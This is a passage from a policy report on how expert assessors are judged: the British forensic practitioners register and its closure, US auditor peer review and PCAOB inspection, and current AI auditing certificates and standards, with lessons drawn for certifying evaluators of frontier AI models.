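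CRFP began work on the specialty in 2004 with help from law enforcement agencies, the British Computer Society and the Academy of Experts, a society for expert witnesses. Sommer attended some of the planning meetings and was nominated at one of them as joint lead assessor. For most of the specialty's life, the other lead was Geoff Fellows, a serving police officer who chaired a forum for practitioners. Sommer had worked mainly for the defence and Fellows for the police, so neither the defence nor the prosecution controlled the standard. But both men belonged to the founding cohort, the first assessors of a scheme, whom nobody could have certified under it beforehand. Kershaw's article lists "Who will assess the assessors?" among the objections that every new register meets. Sommer reports that a few critics doubted whether some of the digital forensics assessors had the necessary experience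 and authority, but he does not answer them.

Other critics thought the casework review was too easy. They wanted applicants to examine a specially prepared hard disk, so that an assessor who knew what was on it could see what they had missed. Sommer objected that CRFP would have needed a new disk for every group of applicants to prevent cheating.

Methods also changed too quickly for assessors to compare an applicant's work with a settled list. Forensic laboratories normally rely on published techniques and separately tested tools, but Sommer argues that computing changes too quickly for publication and testing to keep up. Examiners depended on large software packages whose makers updated them often, and each update should have been fully tested before use. An examiner who waited for the tests would always be behind the devices that suspects were using. A four-year certificate may therefore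 remain valid after the methods it was based on are out of date.

The process was also slow. Applicants spent a surprising amount of time removing confidential details from the reports that the assessor had chosen. Police assessors had long backlogs of casework that took priority, and private assessors had better-paid work. The specialty opened in November 2005, and nearly three years later it had 23 registrants, a small proportion of the country's digital examiners.

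### Why the register closed

The immediate cause of CRFP's closure was a loss of government funding. The Independent reported in March 2009 that ministers had cut the funding, and Sommer says they did so at short notice. CRFP had expected a smaller grant in 2009–10 and none after March 2010, so it closed a year before the grant was due to end. But the Home Office did have money for forensic regulation. Hansard's *Forensic Science Regulator* (2009) gives the Regulator's budget as £1.3 million in both 2008–09 and 2009–10. The Regulator covered laboratories and scientific methods as well as people, so the two bodies' costs aren't directly comparable. Still, CRFP described its grant as small, and the government could probably have found the money if it had wanted to keep the register.

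CRFP said it depended on the grant mainly because registration was voluntary, and the take-up figures support this. Some large employers required registration for new recruits or for promotion, and the register did best in occupations with large employers. Few people applied in occupations where practitioners worked for themselves or already had another regulator. But CRFP also admitted that early forecasts had overstated the number of potential applicants, so mandatory registration alone might not have produced the income its founders expected.

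Requiring every expert to register would have been difficult anyway. Courts sometimes need a specialist who will testify only once, and CRFP itself insisted that judges must be free to hear any evidence they think appropriate. Sommer suggested requiring registration only for people who wrote more than, say, three reports a year. A judge could ask why an unregistered expert should testify, or the legal aid authorities could refuse to pay for one unless there was a good reason to do so. This seems workable, but the government did not adopt it.

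Doubts about the assessments explain why the physicians were absent better than they explain the closure. Some respondents to the 2009 consultation called the assessments dated, haphazard and slow, while others found them broad and deep enough to determine competence. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, thought that any system of accreditation or registration would by itself add little to the quality of expert evidence. Nothing in the documents suggests that ministers ended the grant because CRFP had registered incompetent people.

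The Regulator, Andrew Rennison, had meanwhile reviewed how Britain accredited forensic practitioners, as a minister had asked him to do in May 2008. His consultation paper argued that competence depends as much on an organisation's culture and quality management as on personal ability, so it was logical to assess people as part of their organisation whenever possible. It concluded that further assessment by CRFP would be "unnecessary and disproportionate". The British government has since compared the same two routes, assessing people individually or through their organisation, for AI assurance.

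Rennison published his case against further CRFP assessments more than six weeks before he told his advisory council, on 2 March 2009, that CRFP had agreed to stop trading. The Forensic Science Regulator's *FSR annual report* (2009) dates his consultation paper to 15 January. His summary of the responses instead dates it to 16 March, by which time, it says, CRFP had ceased trading. If that were correct, Rennison might only have been making the best of the closure. But January must be right, because the Forensic Science Advisory Council's *Notes of the eighth meeting* (2009) show members already discussing the paper on 2 March.

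This doesn't prove that ministers cut the grant because of the review. The most likely explanation is that voluntary registration left CRFP dependent on the Home Office, and the Regulator's plan then gave the Home Office a reason to stop funding it. The timing was poor. Sixty-five MPs signed UK Parliament's *Closure Of The Council For The Registration Of Forensic Practitioners* (2009), a motion complaining that CRFP had closed midway through the consultation and left "a hiatus in regulation".

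### Accreditation of organisations and the small providers

Rennison planned for the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) to check forensic providers, mainly against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Each provider would be responsible for the competence of its own staff. He wanted the system in place across police forces and commercial providers by December 2013. He had no statutory powers, so he relied on police contracts, voluntary compliance by the police, and prosecutors' checks on the evidence they used.

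Many respondents to the consultation supported accreditation for laboratories but doubted that it could replace the assessment of individuals. Managers want their staff working on cases, which gives them a reason to pass people who aren't ready. ISO/IEC 17025 also covers laboratory procedures better than the interpretation of evidence. The weaker coverage of interpretation may matter a great deal where the court relies on one person's opinion, though it may matter little for a routine DNA sample.

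UKAS also needed qualified assessors, because assessing organisations instead of individuals still required experts to judge other experts. The minutes of 2 March 2009 record that it was looking for assessors in every area, especially DNA and digital crime, and that commercial considerations were hindering the search.

Accreditation and statutory regulation came slowly. *Accreditation of Forensic Science Providers*, an academic commentary written after March 2019, reports that only three police fingerprint bureaux had accreditation in October 2018. The government first promised the Regulator statutory powers in 2013, according to the *Joint review of forensics and implementation plan* (2019), but Parliament did not pass the Forensic Science Regulator Act until 2021. In *Forensic Science Regulator launches statutory consultation* (2022), the Forensic Capability Network, which supports police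 forensic services, counted 12 police forces with UKAS accreditation for crime scene and digital work.

The statutory code keeps the earlier model. Every forensic unit, including a person who works alone, must run a quality management system and obtain accreditation where the code requires it. The Forensic Science Regulator can now investigate providers and issue compliance notices, although its *Summary of changes proposed for the code of practice* noted that it had not yet carried out an investigation under the Act's main investigative power.

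UK Register of Expert Witnesses' *Response to the Forensic Science Regulator’s Consultation Paper* (2009) welcomed the end of CRFP's approach but warned that compulsory UKAS accreditation would be disproportionately expensive for small firms and individuals, and that many might stop working for the courts. This was Pamplin's directory, and small providers were among its customers, but later figures support his warning. *Accreditation of Forensic Science Providers* puts the cost of a UKAS visit at between £8,000 and £30,000. The lower figure would have paid for 48 years on CRFP's register. The commentary also reports that sole practitioners, small firms and police units were still the main gaps in coverage, and that the cost of accreditation might force some low-income organisations to close.

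It is unclear how much the spending on accreditation improved quality. The same commentary found no formal evaluation showing that accreditation improved forensic work, but it quotes a fingerprint expert at a newly accredited police force who described one real change. Before accreditation, colleagues checked only the fingerprints that an examiner said matched, so they had no good way to catch missed matches. Accreditation led the force to also check fingerprints that an examiner had not matched. CRFP might not have found this gap, because its assessors looked at one person's reports and the fault was in how the whole office checked its work.

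Accreditation did not replace the register for solicitors, because a laboratory's certificate gives a defence lawyer little help in choosing an independent expert. Sommer wrote in 2011 that the Regulator's scheme had nothing to offer lawyers making that choice. Rennison had invited former registrants to join a temporary list in 2009, but his successors hold no record of it. In 2023 a practitioner was still claiming to be on the Regulator's list. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 02-2023* (2023) stated in response that CRFP had never handed over its register, that no official list of practitioners existed, and that claiming to be on one would be a significant breach of the code.

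## Peer review and public inspection of financial auditors

Unlike the cyber security titles and the forensic register, American financial auditing produced figures that show how well the assessors judged. From the late 1970s, accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and the profession published many of the results. Researchers have compared these results with lawsuits, enforcement cases and clients' choices of auditor. In 2002 Congress created a public body to inspect the firms that audit public companies, so researchers can also compare the judgement of peers with that of outsiders.

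Most of this evidence concerns firms. An individual American accountant holds a licence from a state board, which typically requires a degree, a national examination and supervised experience. The board doesn't ask other accountants to read the candidate's audits. Peer reviewers checked whether a firm had sound procedures for producing good audits and followed them. A firm with good procedures can still employ a poor auditor, so the studies are only indirect evidence about judging individuals.

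### How firms reviewed one another

US auditors adopted peer review largely to keep the government from inspecting them. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) recounts that a congressional subcommittee called for government inspections in 1976, after a run of accounting frauds. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, responded in 1977 with a voluntary peer review programme. Too few firms joined, more frauds followed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, threatened to start its own inspections. AICPA members voted against compulsory reviews, then accepted them in a second vote in January 1988.

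Firms that audited public companies had to be reviewed every three years. A firm could ask the AICPA to assemble a team, go to an association of accounting firms, or hire another firm. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, and in 914 of them the reviewed firm had hired another firm. The reviewed firm also paid for the review. The AICPA banned pairs of firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breaches.

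Reviewers examined how the firm protected its independence, managed its staff, chose its clients, carried out its audits and monitored its own performance. They interviewed staff and, for a sample of audits, read the working papers, which record what the auditors did and why. They did not repeat any of the audits. Critics argued that a firm could hide its weaknesses by tidying its paperwork and rehearsing its staff.

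A reviewer could give a clean opinion, an unmodified opinion that listed weaknesses, a modified opinion or an adverse one. According to Lennox and Pittman's *Auditing the auditors* (2010), reviewers listed a weakness in an unmodified opinion if there was more than a remote possibility that the firm had failed to follow auditing standards. They gave a modified opinion if there was evidence that it had failed to follow them, and an adverse opinion in the worst cases. Hilary and Lennox quote an adverse opinion in which reviewers found that five of the six audits they read were substandard. An AICPA committee considered every report and could ask for remedies, such as having an outside consultant check the firm's work before it went out. In December 2001 an AICPA panel voted to expel a firm that had not carried out the remedies it had agreed to.

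The Public Oversight Board, a panel of five people with business and regulatory experience, oversaw the programme on the public's behalf. The accounting firms paid for the board through their membership dues, and its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes how they used their control over its funding. In December 1999 the board agreed to an SEC request to check whether large firms obeyed the rules on independence. Two weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at one of them, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found more than 8,000 violations. In May 2000 the firms' section of the AICPA refused to pay for the checks. The firms then agreed to narrower checks, but by January 2002 they still had not handed over documents that the board had requested in July 2001.

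### Deloitte's last review of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, the energy company whose collapse ended this system of peer review. Deloitte & Touche, another of the five, reviewed Andersen in 1998 and again in 2001, and reported no problems either time.

Deloitte passed Andersen in the second review at the end of December 2001, after Enron had filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. CNN (2002) dates the review to 31 August 2001, but that was the end of the year that Deloitte examined. In November, less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Enron announced that it would correct several years of accounts, and Deloitte extended its review. On 6 December, Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001) quoted Andersen's chief executive on including the firm's Houston office, which had run the Enron audit.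 Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review* reported the result on 3 January 2002.

Deloitte reviewed 240 Andersen audits and gave an unmodified opinion, but it did find faults. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists poor documentation of some procedures, shortcomings in communication with clients' audit committees, and problems with the letters in which a client's managers confirm what they have told the auditor.

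Deloitte did not examine the Enron audit. The AICPA's standards typically excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, and Enron's investors had already sued. This exclusion removed the audits most likely to be bad. The Public Oversight Board pointed out that an unmodified opinion gave no assurance about any individual audit anyway. That is technically a good defence of Deloitte's opinion, but it makes the opinion much less useful.

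Deloitte examined Andersen's policies and training on the kinds of transaction that had brought Enron down, and checked how auditors had handled them in Houston and three other offices. The public record doesn't show whether the failures were confined to the Enron team, or whether reviewers could not detect poor judgement from interviews and working papers because the firm had documented its decisions well enough.

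Leniency between large firms is another possible explanation. According to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by CNN, SEC staff who studied peer reviews of the five largest firms reportedly found major mistakes that the final reports often ignored. If so, the reviewers could recognise bad work but would not report it. However, the Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours following the Andersen review, read Deloitte's working papers and agreed with its opinion. They had less reason than Deloitte to be lenient, although the board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been an Andersen partner until 1981. Experienced overseers who had never worked for one of the five dominant firms were evidently hard to find.

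The board voted on 20 January 2002 to disband, because the SEC's chairman had announced a new regulatory structure without consulting it. It told Congress that regulation had to be independent of the profession but did not want to abolish peer review completely. It proposed that employees of a new institute carry out yearly reviews of firms with more than 100 public clients. Other accounting firms would still review smaller firms, but the institute would choose and pay the reviewers and receive their reports.

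### What Congress put in its place

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board's own staff inspect firms of every size that audit public companies. The first inspection took place in May 2004. Peer review continued, mainly for audits of private companies.

| | Peer review before the PCAOB | PCAOB inspection |
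|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | Usually the reviewed firm | The PCAOB |
| Who does the work | Practising auditors from other firms | Full-time inspectors, who averaged 12 years in public practice in the early years |
| Who pays | The reviewed firm | Public companies, in proportion to their market value |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 public clients, every three years for others |
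| Overall opinion | Yes | No |
| Faults in particular audits | Published if they pointed to a wider problem | Published if serious, without naming the client |
| Faults in the firm's quality controls | Published | Secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months |

Like peer reviewers, PCAOB inspectors tell the firm in advance that they are coming, interview staff and read a sample of working papers, so the fieldwork changed less than it may appear from the table. As Hilary and Lennox note, a firm that could hide its weaknesses from peer reviewers may also be able to hide them from inspectors.

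The inspectors are more independent than peer reviewers, but critics thought they would be less expert. Lennox and Pittman quote Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, an accounting scholar, who called this "a very significant trade-off". Peer reviewers were practising partners and managers who knew current methods and their clients' industries. Inspectors who have left practice lose some of that knowledge over time, which presumably matters more where methods change quickly.

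The PCAOB is financially independent of the profession but depends on politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate left that provision out, so the PCAOB entered 2026 as a separate body with its powers intact. Still, the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and must approve its budget and rules, so the SEC could narrow the inspections without a new law.

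### Whether peer reviewers could tell good firms from bad

Hilary and Lennox tested whether peer review opinions affected companies' choice of auditor. They counted the public companies that each of the 1,001 firms gained and lost as clients in the year after its review. They left out cases in which the auditor had resigned, and they left out Andersen because Enron would have distorted the result.

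Firms with clean opinions increased their number of public clients by 3.5% on average. The number fell by 0.3% at firms whose unmodified opinions listed weaknesses, and by 6.8% at firms with modified or adverse opinions. The last group had only 41 firms, of which 12 had a net loss of clients and two a net gain. Three quarters of all the firms had no net change, which isn't surprising because the median firm had one public client. But the pattern remained after controlling for the firm's size, pending lawsuits and earlier changes in clients.

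Hilary and Lennox give two reasons to doubt that clients would have left bad auditors anyway, without reading the opinions. First, the opinions had no significant link with auditors gaining or losing clients in the year before the review. Second, clients responded to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as a missing internal control, but not to those they could have spotted. However, Hilary and Lennox had to decide subjectively which weaknesses clients could have spotted.

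Clients could have believed peer review opinions that were wrong, so Hilary and Lennox also looked for SEC enforcement cases over misleading accounts. They found cases involving clients of 33 firms, and those firms were less likely than others to have clean opinions. The SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate, so the cases aren't fully independent evidence that the opinions were accurate.

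*Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) used malpractice claims, a measure more independent of the regulators. Drawing on an insurer's files on accounting firms it covered, the study found that peer review findings helped predict claims alleging negligence. Unfavourable findings were also associated with signs of risky practice, which Lennox and Pittman identify as overworked staff and risky clients. A claim is only an allegation, and one insurer's customers may not represent the whole profession. But an insurer has money at stake and no obvious reason to make peer review look good. Insurers of frontier AI developers could eventually keep similar records on evaluators.

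As a third check, Lennox and Pittman compared 545 PCAOB inspection reports, issued up to the end of 2007, with 1,982 peer reviews. Inspectors reported more weaknesses at firms that had received modified or adverse peer reviews, after allowing for firm size. They had also visited those firms first, which suggests that the PCAOB took the peer reviews seriously. It might also mean that inspectors looked harder where they expected trouble.

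*PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* tested whether peer review reports and inspection reports could distinguish good auditors from bad ones. According to Lennox and Pittman, an early version by Gunny and Zhang found that auditors whose inspection reports disclosed breaches of accounting rules had clients with less reliable earnings figures. Peer review reports showed no significant link. These results are hard to reconcile with the insurer's files, though the two studies measured different things.

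Peer reviewers probably could tell better firms from worse ones, but it is much less certain that they reported everything they found. In Hilary and Lennox's sample, they gave only 34 modified and seven adverse opinions, together about 4% of the total. None of the reviewed firms objected to its report. Hilary and Lennox take this as a sign that the reported weaknesses were real, but it could also mean that reviewers reported only what the firm was willing to accept.

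### How the choice of reviewer affected the opinion

Lennox and Pittman found clear signs that firms shopped for reviewers. Across 907 cases in which a firm had two reviews in a row, 18 of the 26 firms that received a modified or adverse opinion then changed reviewer, compared with about a third of those that received an unmodified one. They also found weak evidence that firms' decisions to switch or stay got them better opinions than they would otherwise have received.

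Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave less favourable opinions when they competed with the firm under review. They treated two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were within 50 miles of each other, and the result also held at 150 miles. They worry that reviewers who did not compete were too lenient. A competitor could also have been too harsh, since it might win the clients that its report drove away. The 14 reviews by AICPA-appointed teams, whose members came from several firms, were also harsher than average. The sample is very small, but the result fits the idea that letting firms choose their own reviewers was the main problem.

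### Whether inspections improved audits

Clients seem to have learned less from the PCAOB than from peer reviewers. Lennox and Pittman repeated the test of client gains and losses on the 545 inspection reports and found no significant response. Among firms whose reports listed several weaknesses, 32% gained clients and 34% lost them. The design of the reports is a likely reason. They omit most criticism of quality controls and give no overall opinion. Clients had responded to the information that the PCAOB withholds when it appeared in peer reviews. The reports also list the faults in every audit inspectors sampled, so larger firms, which have more audits sampled, appear worse.

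The inspections may still have been useful, because an inspector can make a firm improve without telling the public. Lennox and Pittman cite a study of 316 reports on small firms in which 22 inspections, or 7%, led a client to correct its published accounts, because the inspectors had found errors that mattered to investors.

Löhlein surveyed 47 studies of peer review and public inspection and concluded that both were linked with better audits, but that the research was not definitive. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they rely on substitutes such as corrected accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also changed many other rules at about the same time, which makes it difficult to attribute any improvement to inspections alone. Löhlein concluded that, overall, investors and other outsiders did not find either kind of report very useful, so Hilary and Lennox's results may be more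 favourable to peer review than the literature as a whole.

In an article for the LSE, Löhlein wrote that inspection directly caused almost half of the small American audit firms to leave the market. If the weakest firms left, the average audit would improve even if no remaining auditor did. But small companies also had fewer auditors to choose from. Accreditation similarly threatened to drive small forensic providers out of the courts.

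### What applies to individual AI evaluators

The evidence on switching applies directly to AI evaluators. Candidates should not be able to choose their assessors or escape a bad assessment by applying elsewhere. The British cyber security scheme meets the first condition better than the second, because candidates can choose among licensed bodies. A scheme for AI evaluators could require applicants to disclose earlier refusals and let its licensed bodies share records of them.

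The Public Oversight Board's plan for smaller firms also seems suited to individuals. A certifying body could choose practising evaluators as assessors, pay them and act as their client. The assessors would bring current expertise to a field that changes faster than accounting, and the candidate would not control the assessment. The body's funding would have to come from a source that neither evaluators nor developers could cut off. A proposed AI counterpart of the PCAOB would face the same funding problem on a larger scale.

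Excluding all of a candidate's competitors might also be a mistake, since competitors were the stricter reviewers. Pairing a competitor with an assessor who has nothing to gain from the candidate's failure would be safer.

The Andersen review suggests that assessors should be free to ask for the candidate's disputed work. For an evaluator, that might be a report that the developer rejected or a test that missed a dangerous capability. The evaluator's contract would have to let an assessor read it, as CHECK contracts let the NCSC read testers' reports.

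Audit clients' responses to peer review opinions are a poor guide to how AI developers would respond. Hilary and Lennox assume that most companies want a good auditor, because investors charge less for capital when they trust the accounts. A frontier developer may gain less from a demanding evaluator, and could lose a product launch. Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, since the issuers they rate usually pay them. Unless regulators, insurers or investors give developers a reason to care about an evaluator's quality, a poor peer assessment might even make the evaluator more attractive to them.

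Peer reviewers also had detailed auditing standards, so they could say that a firm had omitted a required disclosure or failed to plan an audit properly. AI assessors would often have to decide what an evaluator should have done before judging whether the evaluator did it.

The accounting profession judged individual auditors, but mostly after something had gone wrong. An AICPA committee examined lawsuits that alleged failed audits and could refer the auditors to an ethics division. The committee did not meet the auditors and only occasionally read their working papers. The ethics division then deferred its investigation until the lawsuit ended, which often took years. From 2001, the firm had to act in the meantime by dismissing or retiring the auditor, taking them off public company audits or supervising them more closely. A certifying body for AI evaluators would need a similar interim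 measure, because a certificate that stays valid throughout a long investigation could mislead people who rely on it.

Checking whether the assessors were right would also be much harder. At the rate of modified and adverse opinions in Hilary and Lennox's sample, a scheme with 100 candidates would fail about four, too few to show whether they were worse evaluators than those who passed.

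## Existing AI auditing certificates and the British plan for a profession

AI auditors can already choose among several certificates. PECB, ISACA and ForHumanity issue three of the better documented ones, and all three rely mainly on examinations. None appears to have practising auditors judge a candidate's finished work, as assessors for the British forensic register did.

### Three certificates compared

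PECB, a company that certifies people against international standards, offers a Lead Auditor certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and procedures that an organisation uses to govern the AI it develops or uses. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit information technology, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate as an extra qualification for experienced auditors. ForHumanity, a nonprofit, writes criteria for auditing AI systems and trains people to apply them. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) mentions more than 1,500 contributors to this work.

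PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* requires the most experience of the three, and ForHumanity requires the least. The training company Digicomp gives the format of the ISACA examination on its course page, *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*.

| | PECB Lead Auditor | ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | ForHumanity Certified Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | People with five years' work experience, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of audit work | Holders of certain auditing or accounting titles | Anyone who takes the free training |
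| Examination | Three hours, multiple choice, 70% to pass | Two and a half hours, 90 multiple-choice questions | A series of examinations |
| Other checks | PECB reviews a CV and two references | ISACA relies on the earlier title | None listed |
| Subject | How to audit an organisation's AI management system | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques | How to audit AI systems against ForHumanity's criteria |

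To check a candidate's experience, PECB asks for a list of employers and projects, with a contact for each, and confirms that the hours add up. The 300 hours can include planning audits, drafting reports and following up on faults, and the scheme doesn't say that any of those hours must involve AI. PECB doesn't ask to see the reports or interview the candidate, so it cannot tell whether the audits were any good.

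The certificate lasts three years. To renew it, a lead auditor must record 90 hours of relevant activity, which can include training, private study and conferences as well as audits, so a holder could apparently renew without auditing anything. ISACA's certificate also lasts three years. Holders renew it through continuing education, with no second examination, according to *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, an entry in O*NET OnLine, an American database of occupations. British penetration testers, by contrast, must pass a technical examination again every three years.

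ISACA requires candidates for its AI auditing certificate to hold an earlier professional title, and relies on the issuer of that title to judge whether they can audit. ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one* lists its own certificate for information-systems auditors, a certificate for internal auditors and several accountancy titles. ISACA first accepted three titles, and its *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* extended the list to more accountants outside the United States. The requirement suits an accountant whose client has started to use AI in its lending decisions, but it excludes a researcher who has spent five years testing language models and holds none of these titles.

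ForHumanity has the opposite problem, because it admits almost anyone who can pass its examinations. Its advantage is that it offers separate certificates for European data protection law, the Children's Code and New York City's rules on bias in hiring software, so a buyer can see which rules the holder has studied. All its certified auditors must take ForHumanity's *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)*, a course on its own manuals and criteria. ISO/IEC 17024 treats both training and certifying people as a threat to impartiality, although nobody else may offer an equivalent course on ForHumanity's criteria.

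There are so many certificates that buyers have trouble telling which ones are meaningful. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training. Nearly all of them thought that some form of certification or accreditation would be useful. But one interviewee with a stake in certification said that some certificates imply real capability while others just look nice, and added, "it's hard to know which." Another said that many people already doing the work didn't need another certificate. If experienced auditors don't apply, a certificate could come to suggest that its holder is a beginner.

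Accreditation could help buyers tell the certificates apart. PECB says its scheme complies with ISO/IEC 17024, but a certifying body's own claim is weaker evidence than an outside check. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates in AI assurance, so a British buyer could not rely on UKAS having checked them. This doesn't show that the certificates are poor, since accreditation bodies in other countries may have checked some of them.

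### What an audit of a management system examines

An auditor who checks an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 examines how it manages AI, in two stages. In the first, the auditor mainly reviews the organisation's documents and its readiness for a full audit. In the second, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and samples records to find out whether they follow the documented procedures.

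A frontier developer's policy might require a test for biological misuse before every release and a senior manager's approval of the result. The auditor could pick several releases and check that the test came before the launch, that the right manager signed, and that someone acted on any bad result. These checks could uncover a serious failure, but all the records could be in order even if the test was so easy that a dangerous model would pass.

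To notice that the test was too easy, an evaluator would have to know whether better prompts, extra tools or further training would have drawn more ability out of the model, and whether the questions resemble what a real attacker would need. None of the seven domains in PECB's syllabus covers this. Candidates must distinguish machine learning, deep learning and neural networks, and explain the stages of an AI system's life. The syllabus's closest reference to testing a model is "technical verification", which appears in a list of ways to gather evidence. Passing the examination therefore shows very little about a person's skill in testing a frontier model.

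The certificate is better evidence of the other skills an auditor needs. A holder should know how to take a sample, trace a claim back to the records and decide which faults matter. These skills would help an auditor find out who in a company could overrule a bad test result. They would have been less useful for spotting the weak survey that METR found in Anthropic's risk report.

Good management does not guarantee a safe system either. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought the link between the two was tenuous, because a company can meet a process standard with minimal or superficial effort.

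Experience of testing other kinds of AI may not transfer to frontier models. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) describes how computer scientists from Northeastern University audited a Pymetrics hiring algorithm in 2020. They found that it selected roughly the same proportion of men and women, and of people from different racial groups, but the audit did not prove that it chose the best candidates. A general-purpose model can produce a much wider range of outputs, and its evaluators often have no agreed measure to calculate. Groves and colleagues also point out that evaluating frontier systems takes different skills from auditing older predictive models.

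### ISO/IEC 42006 and the people who audit management systems

In July 2025 ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It sets out what these bodies should require of the auditors they use, but it is not a certificate for individuals.

Each auditor must have an education equivalent to university level and four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. They must also have 24 hours of relevant training and, within the last five years, have worked on at least three audits of management systems or spent ten days auditing them. One year of work related to AI is a low requirement for someone examining a frontier developer, though the body must also make sure that its team understands the client's technology and business.

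Before acting as an auditor under ISO/IEC 42006, a trainee must take part in at least one full certification audit and one follow-up audit while a more experienced auditor supervises and evaluates them. This comes closer to peer assessment than anything in the PECB, ISACA or ForHumanity schemes, because the experienced auditor sees the trainee at work and can notice what a written report would leave out. However, both people may work for the same body, which presumably wants more auditors to send to clients. A scheme for AI evaluators could use the same method with a supervisor from another organisation, if the developer gave that supervisor access.

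The founding cohort problem also arose with ISO/IEC 42006. The leader of an audit team should have gained experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but such people were bound to be scarce when the standard was new. For up to two years after the year of publication, audits of information-security management can therefore count instead. This is a sensible way to start when a related occupation does nearly the same work, but penetration testing overlaps less with frontier evaluation. Penetration testers could probably judge some tests of safeguards, but it is not clear that they could judge a test of whether a model deceives its developer.

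The standard requires every auditor to understand AI, management systems and the principles of auditing, but team members may divide up knowledge of the technical activity being examined. Like this standard, CHECK covers the whole team as well as its members.

ISO/IEC 42006 has stricter rules on independence than those for evaluators inside frontier companies. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Its staff may lecture on public courses if they give only generic information. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with rules like these, although the standard does not apply to embedded evaluation.

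Before an audit starts, the certification body must ask the client whether it will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, on grounds of confidentiality. If the body concludes that it cannot audit properly without that information, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants suitable access. Certified evaluators could have the same duty to refuse. A published rule might make refusing easier for evaluators who depend on a few developers for work.

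Every certificate for a management system must state that it does not authorise the organisation to label its products. A developer can say that an outside body has checked how it manages AI, but not that the body has certified its model. The public may confuse the two. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before reaching the market.

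### The algorithmic auditors' association and the Seville Declaration

Researchers called for checks on AI auditors before most of these certificates and standards existed. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) opens by quoting the view that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". It surveyed people who audited algorithms and recommended a formal system for evaluating and potentially accrediting them.

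The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) began in late 2023. Its founders included former Twitter executive Rumman Chowdhury, Ramak Molavi Vasse'i of the Mozilla Foundation, and the heads of two auditing firms, Shea Brown of BABL AI and Gemma Galdon-Clavell of Eticas. They planned a code of conduct, then training and eventually certification. Brown told Semafor that everyone was talking about standards and overlooking the people who would have to do the auditing.

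The founders wanted auditors to answer to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to the companies they examined. This principle is admirable but hard to follow, because the company usually pays for the audit. Groves and colleagues call an auditor with a contract from the company a second party, and one without such a contract a third party. By that definition, much commercial AI auditing is not third-party work. An association whose members live on client fees would have to decide which ties to allow, since the founders' principle doesn't settle that.

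By July 2025 the association offered training programmes and codes of conduct, according to Groves and colleagues. One of its working groups also wrote an Audit Body of Knowledge, a reference work on what auditors should know. Civic Tech Guide's entry, *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)*, lists professional certification among the association's activities but doesn't explain what a candidate must do or who judges the result. Two competitors, BABL AI and ForHumanity, were already certifying auditors under their own programmes, and a co-founder of the association ran one of the two organisations.

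In June 2025 the association joined Stanford University and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in a conference in Seville. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Stanford Conference on AI Auditing* lists the EU AI Office, ISACA, the AI companies Cohere and Scale, and the insurance firm Armilla AI among the guests. Participants then issued a statement, which A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025) reproduces. A-LIGN is a compliance auditing firm, and one of its vice-presidents leads the working group that wrote the Body of Knowledge.

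The declaration is useful mainly because its signatories, many of whom sold or taught AI auditing, admitted that their field lacked consistent terms, clear limits on what an audit covers, professional standards and agreed methods. They also found limited agreement on what qualifications a thorough audit requires. Assessors would need most of these things before they could fail a candidate and defend the decision.

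The signatories promised to define core competencies and ethical principles, align their work with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006, and involve the people whom AI systems affect. They would first write and test "minimum viable audit" frameworks for different uses of AI. That seems better than starting with a certificate, because an assessor could compare a candidate's audit with an agreed minimum. But the declaration set no deadline and gave nobody the authority to settle disagreements. Stanford University's *Stanford AI Auditing Conference* (2025) mentioned plans for a larger conference late that year.

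The interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest why a voluntary association might struggle to settle who should certify AI auditors. The interviewees disagreed on this, and many proposed their own organisation. They generally agreed that the certifier should have the support of a government or a national accreditation scheme. Two also wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who broke professional norms. The IAAA could write rules, but it had no such backing.

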